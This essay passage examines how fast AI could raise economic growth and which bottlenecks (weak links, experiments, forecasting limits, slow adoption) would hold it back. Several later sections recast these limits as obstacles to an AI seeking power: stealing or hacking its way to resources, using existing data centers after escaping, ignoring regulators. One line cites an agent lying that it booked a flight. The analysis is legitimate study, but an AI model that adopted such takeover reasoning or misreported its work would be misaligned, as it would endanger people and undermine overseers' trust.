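| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 7.20 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

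Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, and its size depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist reports Jones's estimate that output would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced half of all inputs, which matches the formula when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.75, the same change would multiply output by eight. Once σ reaches 1, making one task unlimited makes output unlimited.

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes and that the people who used to do the automated work don't move to other tasks. If they moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise further. In an economy where wages are the only cost and σ is 1/2, automating half the work would then multiply output by four instead of two. Programmers can't all quickly become electricians, though, so the gain would probably be between the two.

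When σ is below 1, a task also earns less in total as it becomes more plentiful. If two tasks each account for half of costs and σ is 1/2, making one of them ten times as plentiful raises total output by 82 percent, but that task's share of income falls from 50 to 9 percent and its total earnings fall by two-thirds. Something similar happened to computers. Their share of US business income rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, while the amount of computing grew enormously.

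### Freezing the machines of 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used this approach to ask how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

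To apply the model to the US economy, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over by each decade. No government agency collects that figure, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that researches a question and writes a report. They call this step their "heroic measurement". The tool listed tasks that each industry had needed for decades and that a person could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. For private business as a whole, its answers implied that machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

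They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They used this assumption and the official statistics to calculate that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

They then imagined that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while existing kinds of machine kept improving as they actually did. Growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that additional machines and labour do not account for) would have been 87 percent lower between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become very good at a third of the work, but the tasks that people still did would have limited growth.

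This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the rate it reported, their advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The result also depends on σ, which they set at 0.3. A value of 0.1 would lower the 87 percent to 57, and 0.5 would raise it to 134, meaning that productivity would have fallen. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check that ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but consistent answers could still be inaccurate about, for example, how people built cars in 1957.

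If the estimate is roughly right, it also gives some support to people who expect AI to speed up growth. Most past growth came from giving machines more kinds of work, and AI companies intend to do the same.

### Slow growth or an explosion around 2060

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in production and research, which increases output and pays for more research.

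In one simulation, AI continues the historical trend in private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. The results for the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3 percent of them.

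In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless people always have to do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, and the model stops being a useful guide around then.

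The two simulations differ mainly in Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly ideas lead to further ideas. If Φ is below 1 and the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95, so with n at 1 percent the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, though the economy takes far more than a century to approach it. In the fast one Φ is about 2, and growth never settles at a constant rate. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a fairly small error in the historical estimates could mean that growth eventually explodes even in the slow simulation.

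Neither simulation is a forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US growth rate in 2025.

The numbers have also changed between drafts, as the March 2026 version said they might. In a February talk summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation and expected any explosion to take at least 75 years. Jones's slides from May show growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case. By July the paper used a σ of 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. The general argument has stayed the same, but the exact dates are not reliable.

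### The forecasts of 2024 and what came after

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first released as a working paper in 2024, he predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6 percent of the tasks in the US economy in that time. He excluded construction and most other work that involves the physical world, as well as jobs that depend on dealing with people, such as psychiatry.

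Acemoglu multiplies the share of costs that AI affects by the average saving. If AI made 5 percent of the economy's work 10 percent cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by about 0.5 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over a decade that adds up to about 7 percent, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1 percent.

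Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to do few tasks and save little on each, and better AI could change both. Weak links have little to do with this disagreement, because σ makes almost no difference to the total when savings are small.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. He added that very large gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. I find 5 percent hard to reconcile with AI agents that, by October, were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them. He could fairly answer that research at an AI company is a tiny and unusual part of the economy.

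Jones himself has since helped to write a much faster scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, compared three possibilities for 2030, all with σ at 0.5:

- With modest change, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI.
- With substantial change, it is 8.3 percent higher.
- With extreme change, it is 32 percent higher and growing by 15 percent a year, while AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

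They do not say how likely each scenario is, but the extreme one shows that an economy with weak links can still grow very fast for a while if AI takes over enough work quickly enough.

Even in that scenario, AI adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by speeding up research. Korinek and colleagues explain that physical tasks still hold research back and that new ideas take years to accumulate. They think their figure is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

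It is not yet clear from official statistics whether AI is raising productivity. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, described the evidence that AI was responsible as thin. Output grew about two percentage points faster than employment in 2025, but it has done so in nearly a third of the years since 1950. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, however, Imas (2026) thought in March that the newly revised figures showed signs of gains from AI.

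### When machines do everything

If AI and robots could do every task, human labour would no longer be a weak link. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are among the researchers who have emphasised that growth could then become explosive. Investment can double a country's factories in a few years, but people are the one input in these models that it can't increase.

If production needs no workers, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and part of that output goes into making more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output and that 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the stock grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent. If better machines produce 80 cents, it grows by 11 percent, and if they produce $1.60, it grows by 27 percent. Today such growth would soon slow, because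 nobody would be available to operate the additional machines.

Jones and Tonetti accept this argument, and their own simulations show explosive growth when machines take over every task. They disagree with the optimists about how soon that will happen. They expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If tasks like these made up 5 percent of all tasks and the output of every other task became unlimited, total output would rise only about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3.

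Growth might take off before machines can do every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

Even full automation would leave some inputs scarce. As Conversable Economist points out, AI can't create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti's model contains only machines and labour, so the growth explosion it describes would run into further limits. But an economy could become many times larger before it ran out of land, so these limits are no reason to expect growth to stay near 2 percent.

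### Can the past reveal σ?

Jones and Tonetti chose their value of σ from studies of how easily machines replace workers. The preferred estimate in one review of those studies was 0.3, while two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits. Firms can also respond to high wages by giving machines new tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

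But all these studies describe economies in which people did whatever machines could not. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that some quantities economists treat as fixed may change as AI improves. For example, AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries, so that finding new ideas gets harder more slowly than it used to. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input besides machines and people. Investment could increase their number and ease the shortage of human labour.

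Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This seems only half right to me. A car needs wheels whether a person or a robot fits them, and extra engines can't replace missing wheels. But if robots can fit the wheels, a shortage of fitters lasts only until someone builds more robots. Better AI may therefore make each shortage much shorter without changing σ much.

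The estimate is also less certain than it looks in the simulations. Korinek and colleagues note that studies have found values both below and above 1, and with a value above 1 there are no weak links in this sense. The falling share of income that goes to computers is good evidence for a low value, but that evidence comes from a period when computers still needed people to tell them what to do.

### Robots and redesigned work

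AI might overcome a shortage of workers by building robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks AI can already learn well enough to control such robots, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training. Jones's slow simulation implies that such robots will not arrive until the 2040s or later, and Bayesian Investor thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement.

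Much of the evidence for the argument is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer. Bayesian Investor simply asserts that this pattern will carry over to physical work, and the economists have not tested that claim either. Korinek and colleagues left rapid progress in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios stop in 2030.

Even a good robot would not affect growth much until it existed in large numbers. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so replacing a tenth of them one for one would take about 360 million robots. If factories could make robots as fast as they now make cars and vans, that would take about four years, or less if each robot worked day and night. But those factories do not exist yet. The robots could arrive much sooner than in the slow simulation and still take far longer than the weeks that the strong form of the conversion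 claim requires.

Firms can also change the work to suit the machines they have. In the 1950s nobody could build a machine that handled sacks, barrels and crates as well as a dockworker. Shipping companies put the cargo into standard steel boxes that a crane could lift, and the task of handling each item separately at the dock largely disappeared. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as tilling a field with a tractor instead of an ox, but they keep the list of tasks fixed.

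Coey adds that inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding production back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds something similar for investment. When tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, which are the ones machines do badly.

He also thinks people and AI may do the hardest tasks together. An electrician with an AI assistant might finish a rewiring job in half the time, even though no robot could do it alone. Jones and Tonetti assume that people's productivity at the tasks they keep rises by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". If AI raised that rate, even an economy with permanent weak links would grow faster.

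These are good criticisms of the model, but they do not show that growth will be fast. Inventors have always had reasons to work on bottlenecks, and growth still stayed near 2 percent. Redesigning work is also slow. Shipping containers could not replace dockworkers until new cranes, ships and ports were built. Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a model that includes them.

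### Growth and power

The weak form of the conversion claim survives all this easily, and the economists would agree with it.

The strong form of the belief is hard to defend where a plan involves making new things. An AI that needed a robot army could not build the factories in a week, however much thinking it did. But the economists' argument is about production, and their models do not cover an AI that steals, hacks or persuades its way to things that already exist. An AI that could do that might not need to produce much.

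The difference between economic growth and power matters for the middle form. GDP measures what everyone produces, while power depends on what one actor can do when others object. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. A company that gained control of 1 percent of it would have $300 billion a year to spend, even if the economy did not grow. If everyone's income doubled, the economy would be much larger, but nobody would gain much advantage over anyone else.

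Someone who wants power also doesn't need every task in the economy. Bayesian Investor says that caring for dementia patients may resist automation but isn't necessary for expanding Elon Musk's empire. An AI trying to take over would need electricity, chips and people or robots to act for it, and only a shortage of those would hold it back. This is one reason not to take much comfort from slow growth. Balsinde suggests in a summary that weak links may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks, but Jones warns that they may bring some harms sooner.

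Prices are a bigger problem for the middle form. When something becomes plentiful, its owners usually earn less from it, and the owners of whatever is still scarce can charge more. If many companies sold nearly the same artificial intelligence, most of the income could go to the owners of power stations, land and chip factories. An AI that had only its intelligence to sell would struggle to buy these things. It would need either a large enough lead over other AIs to keep its work scarce, or a way to get them without paying the market price.

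## Experiments, unpredictability and slow adoption

Even an AI with unlimited money would have to wait for some things, because money doesn't make bacteria divide faster. Dario Amodei made delays like this central to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how powerful AI could improve the world. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with extra land, labour or capital if everything else stayed the same. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

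### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that could keep these returns low:

- The speed of the outside world: cells grow and machines move at a pace that thinking does not change.
- Missing data: a researcher who lacks the right measurements often can't make up for them by being clever.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even the most powerful AI could not predict them much better than people or computers do today.
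- Human constraints: laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits all slow change down.
- Physical laws: nobody can break them.

Physical laws are the firmest of these limits, but current technology can be far from reaching them. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a commenter on the essay estimated that a recent Nvidia chip uses about ten million times that minimum. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time, though never to remove them completely.

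In biology, he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, about ten times the normal speed. A few tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, account for much of the field's progress, and he thinks more talented researchers would find such tools much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Some of those years went into experiments to find out what CRISPR does, which weakens the example. Researchers first demonstrated that it protects bacteria in 2007.

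Amodei would not rule out 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Even spread over ten years, 1,000 years of progress averages 100 per year, so the two views are consistent only if progress is much slower in the early years, while animal experiments run and people build new laboratories. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted Amodei's passage on marginal returns, expects slower progress than Amodei does because he gives more weight to human imperfections and existing institutions.

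Some people in AI safety think Amodei has in effect given up on superintelligence. One commenter on his essay complained that it describes about a million AIs slightly smarter than the best humans and then, for five to ten years, nothing smarter. The commenter saw no reason for progress to stop there, and doubted that anyone could be confident that so much extra thinking would find no way around the delays. The commenter expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat top human experts in 2027 and people went as fast as possible. That would be far more energy than the Earth receives from the sun, so most of the equipment would have to be in space by then.

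An Anthropic employee replied that people probably don't want the world to change that fast, but still gave a 30 to 40 percent chance that powerful AI would lead to nanotechnology, self-copying space probes and similar things within Amodei's five to ten years.

The objection is partly about the definition of superintelligence. By the usual definition, millions of fast copies that each surpass a Nobel laureate already qualify. The substantive disagreement is about how much more a still greater intelligence would achieve, and neither side has evidence from such a system. The commenters are right that Amodei offers little argument for where the returns start to fall. But saying there might be a way around a delay does not show that there is one, or that an AI could find it quickly.

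Amodei also writes in the essay that many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI would not want to do them. The human constraints he describes therefore apply mainly to an AI that respects them. An AI that wanted to take over would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it would not have to wait for a regulator's permission to use them.

### Fields where thinking is enough

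AI has advanced very fast in mathematics, where the speed of the outside world hardly matters. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Aaronson reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an OpenAI model then solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

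On October 6 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in computer science, as Scott Aaronson describes in another post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns how well we can approximate the answers to problems that are too hard to solve perfectly. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups and separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A known method always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best split would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88 percent is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method can do it unless there are also fast methods for every problem in a huge family of famously difficult ones. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

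An AI can work on a proof like this as fast as its chips allow, because it can check each step without measuring anything in a laboratory, recruiting volunteers or getting permission. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically.

Theoretical physics is a more complicated case. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, for less than $3 each on average, although a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Agents were about as accurate without web search and the background papers. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade other physics tests, and also found broken evaluations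 and leading benchmarks that models had nearly solved.

Models look less impressive in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Five models fully solved between 49 and 68 percent of problems that asked them to derive published results. On problems that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what would follow, they solved between 19 and 74 percent without tools. Tools helped four of the models complete more of these problems, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. *PHYRD* marks each part of a problem in detail, which may partly explain the weaker results, since a model can reach a correct final answer with incomplete reasoning.

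*TheoPhysEval* notes that, despite their high scores, agents have not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics. One likely reason is that each test problem comes with the question already chosen, and choosing a good question is a large part of research. Physicists also want to know which of several consistent theories describes the real world. A calculation can't settle that the way a proof settles a theorem, so they may have to wait years for someone to build a detector.

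### Fields that have to wait

Biologists often have to wait for their experiments. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires inserting a piece of DNA into a cell, which takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but human cells divide only about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Biologists can't reliably predict even whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a particular plant gene, so they have to test it.

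Suppose a project takes 50 rounds, each with a week of thinking and a week of laboratory work, and each round depends on the previous result. The project takes 100 weeks. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 50 weeks for the laboratory work. To finish in ten weeks, it would also have to reach the answer in ten rounds, by choosing better experiments or running many at the same time. A smarter researcher can save rounds, but how many depends on how much each experiment reveals.

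Experiments also fail for reasons that the written instructions don't mention. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months working out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot that followed the instructions perfectly would have had the same problem, and an AI that never saw the dish would have had no reason to suspect the gasket.

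AI has made some of the design work much easier. The program BindCraft, for example, is very good at designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. But *AI After Drug Development*, an Asterisk interview about AI in medicine, cites the biologist Claus Wilke's argument that such programs have many gaps. Researchers still have to test the designs extensively and need good judgment to use them.

Tests on people take longest. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, so instant design would have saved less than 1 percent of the time. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated.

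Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but most of that delay was avoidable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that they normally ran one after another. Money and permission saved much more time than a cleverer design could have. An AI trying to speed up medicine would need people to give it both.

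### Can AI learn from less?

One reply is that laboratory work can speed up too. McCarty points to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* takes. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. Many biologists hope to build a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments, but getting the data for it would first require a great many experiments. Commenters on Amodei's essay think robots could do laboratory work at least ten times as fast as people. That seems possible for tasks such as pipetting, but much less so for steps that require waiting.

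A second reply is that AI could learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses driving as an example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The difference is probably data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. The group sees no reason for AI to stop at or below the human level. The comparison slightly overstates teenagers' data efficiency, because they start with 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. But an AI could also apply earlier learning to a new task.

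Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Today's methods might need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought expects AI researchers to find methods that need far less data before anyone has to collect so much, and concludes that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. The argument's weak point is that most skills take practice. A surgeon who learned twice as much from every operation would still have to operate, and AI companies have few recordings of most kinds of work. Better methods would reduce the practice an AI needs, but nobody knows by how much.

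These delays weaken the strong form of the conversion claim most. An AI that needed a new organism within a month could fit in only about four rounds of week-long experiments. Plans that rely on computer code would face shorter delays, since an AI can often test code in seconds. The middle form allows years, enough for hundreds of week-long rounds if nobody interferes.

### How much of the future anyone can predict

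Anyone who wants to gain power has to guess what other people will do. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would gain little advantage here. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control and which will change society over decades. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. (They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

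They base the prediction on irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no amount of skill can remove. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. If someone gives an event a probability q, the score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it does not, so lower is better. If the event's true chance is p, the average score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Giving the right probability removes only the second part. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores 0.22. If good human forecasters are already this close to the true chances, even a vastly more intelligent AI could improve on their average score by only 0.01.

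But the true chance depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can sort those 70-percent events into two-thirds that have a 95 percent chance of happening and one-third that have a 20 percent chance, which still averages 70 percent. This forecaster's average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.085, so more than half of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might be able to sort elections this way. More reading would not help where the missing fact did not exist yet, such as the choice of a voter who is still undecided.

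The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the current best for the best possible. The group concedes that forecasting is a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to use, since it may be closer to its limit than most skills.

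The test results so far don't settle the matter. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better) on its ForecastBench test, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, while the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that, if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Matching them would not refute the prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better. Narayanan and Kapoor also left some room for argument, because they were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities consistently too high or too low).

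### What hurricane forecasts show

Weather is a good test of claims about limits because it is chaotic. A small error in measuring today's weather grows into a large error in the forecast, so returns on better measurement fall very quickly. If the error doubled every two days, halving the initial error would give forecasters only two more days of useful predictions, and ten more days would require an initial error 32 times smaller.

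Even so, AI has recently improved hurricane forecasts considerably. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. The center's forecasters are highly trained and already had excellent computer models, yet their accuracy was still below the limit of what is possible.

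This is good evidence that a ceiling can be higher than people suppose, but weaker evidence about politics. Weather models learn from decades of measurements across the whole planet, and the atmosphere obeys the same physical laws each year. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and the parties, candidates and issues change in between. People, unlike hurricanes, also react to forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and the harm flattering chatbots can do surprised most observers, while some dangers many people had expected soon, such as AI manipulating elections, had not appeared.

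A small advantage in forecasting can still be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. A trader who wins 52 percent of even bets has only a 52 percent chance of being ahead after one bet, but about a 90 percent chance after 1,000 bets of the same size. An AI could therefore make money from slightly better forecasts if its rivals did not have them too. The same advantage would help much less in overthrowing a government, which an AI might be able to try only once.

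### From invention to everyday use

AI can also be very capable without changing much, because people have to start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps. Invention is developing new AI methods, innovation is developing products that use them, and diffusion is the spread of those products through society, which starts with individual decisions to adopt them. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

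A different constraint limits the speed of each step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan warns of a big gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Products also have to be reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, and losing a game harmed no one. A self-driving car that learns from its mistakes can kill someone, so companies had to expand their tests slowly.

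Epic, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

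Then people have to reorganise their work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. They gained much more once they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required hiring and training people differently. Much of what people know about their own workplace isn't written down, so every organisation has to work out some of these changes for itself.

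The figures for 2026 fit this account fairly well. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December article in Fortune, reported that a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to the Census Bureau, and that the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though models had become far more capable. If a lack of capability were the main thing holding companies back, that share should have risen.

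Counting users can also exaggerate how much people rely on a technology. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

### Who has to adopt it?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors said they already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving the hospital. In another, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. General AI can spread like this because people can talk to it as they would to an assistant, without buying special equipment or redesigning their work.

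These figures are weak evidence of how far people rely on AI, since a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without giving it control of a ward. The group's more important point is that its scenario doesn't require most of the economy to adopt AI quickly, only the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies have few regulators and plenty of skill, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of their research with AI. In one survey, 51 percent of American government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

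This reply is strong where power is concerned. The McKinsey figures don't weaken it, because businesses that fail to profit from AI don't slow the army's use of it. The reply is weaker for plans that involve factories, and the group itself accepts that there are more barriers to using AI in industry. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related criticism that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude that AI is a normal technology from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

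People can also refuse to have data centers built near them. On November 3, 2026, residents of ten American states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, by CNBC's count, and opposed the data centers in nearly every case (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so people can slow AI without having any view about superintelligence.

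These votes will probably delay construction and make it more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop it, because companies can look for sites elsewhere. They also don't affect existing data centers, which an escaped AI would presumably use first. National politics moves more slowly, and Amodei compares it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Slow institutions both hinder and help an ambitious AI, since a ministry that takes two years to approve a new system may take just as long to notice what is wrong with it.

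### What both camps accept

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* met at a workshop and tried to find an important disagreement about the near future, but couldn't. That November, the two groups published a joint article in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which both groups define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches this level, with companies handing over tasks slowly and weak links holding back their work. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at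 all.

They expected AI to do as well as human experts on most existing tests within a few years, and to be at least as important as the internet. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. An AI can do a task well on average and still fail in ways that no travel agent would, such as getting lost on the website and then lying that it had booked the flight.

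One of their shared expectations already looks too cautious. They thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's models made such a discovery in 2026. This fits the difference between fields, because AI progressed faster than they forecast in mathematics, where it depended least on the outside world.

The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI would come from. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to improve rapidly inside AI companies once it automates AI research, and then to overcome obstacles outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI has to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and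 that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up is therefore a reason to trust Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable less, though it doesn't show that AI has overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory.

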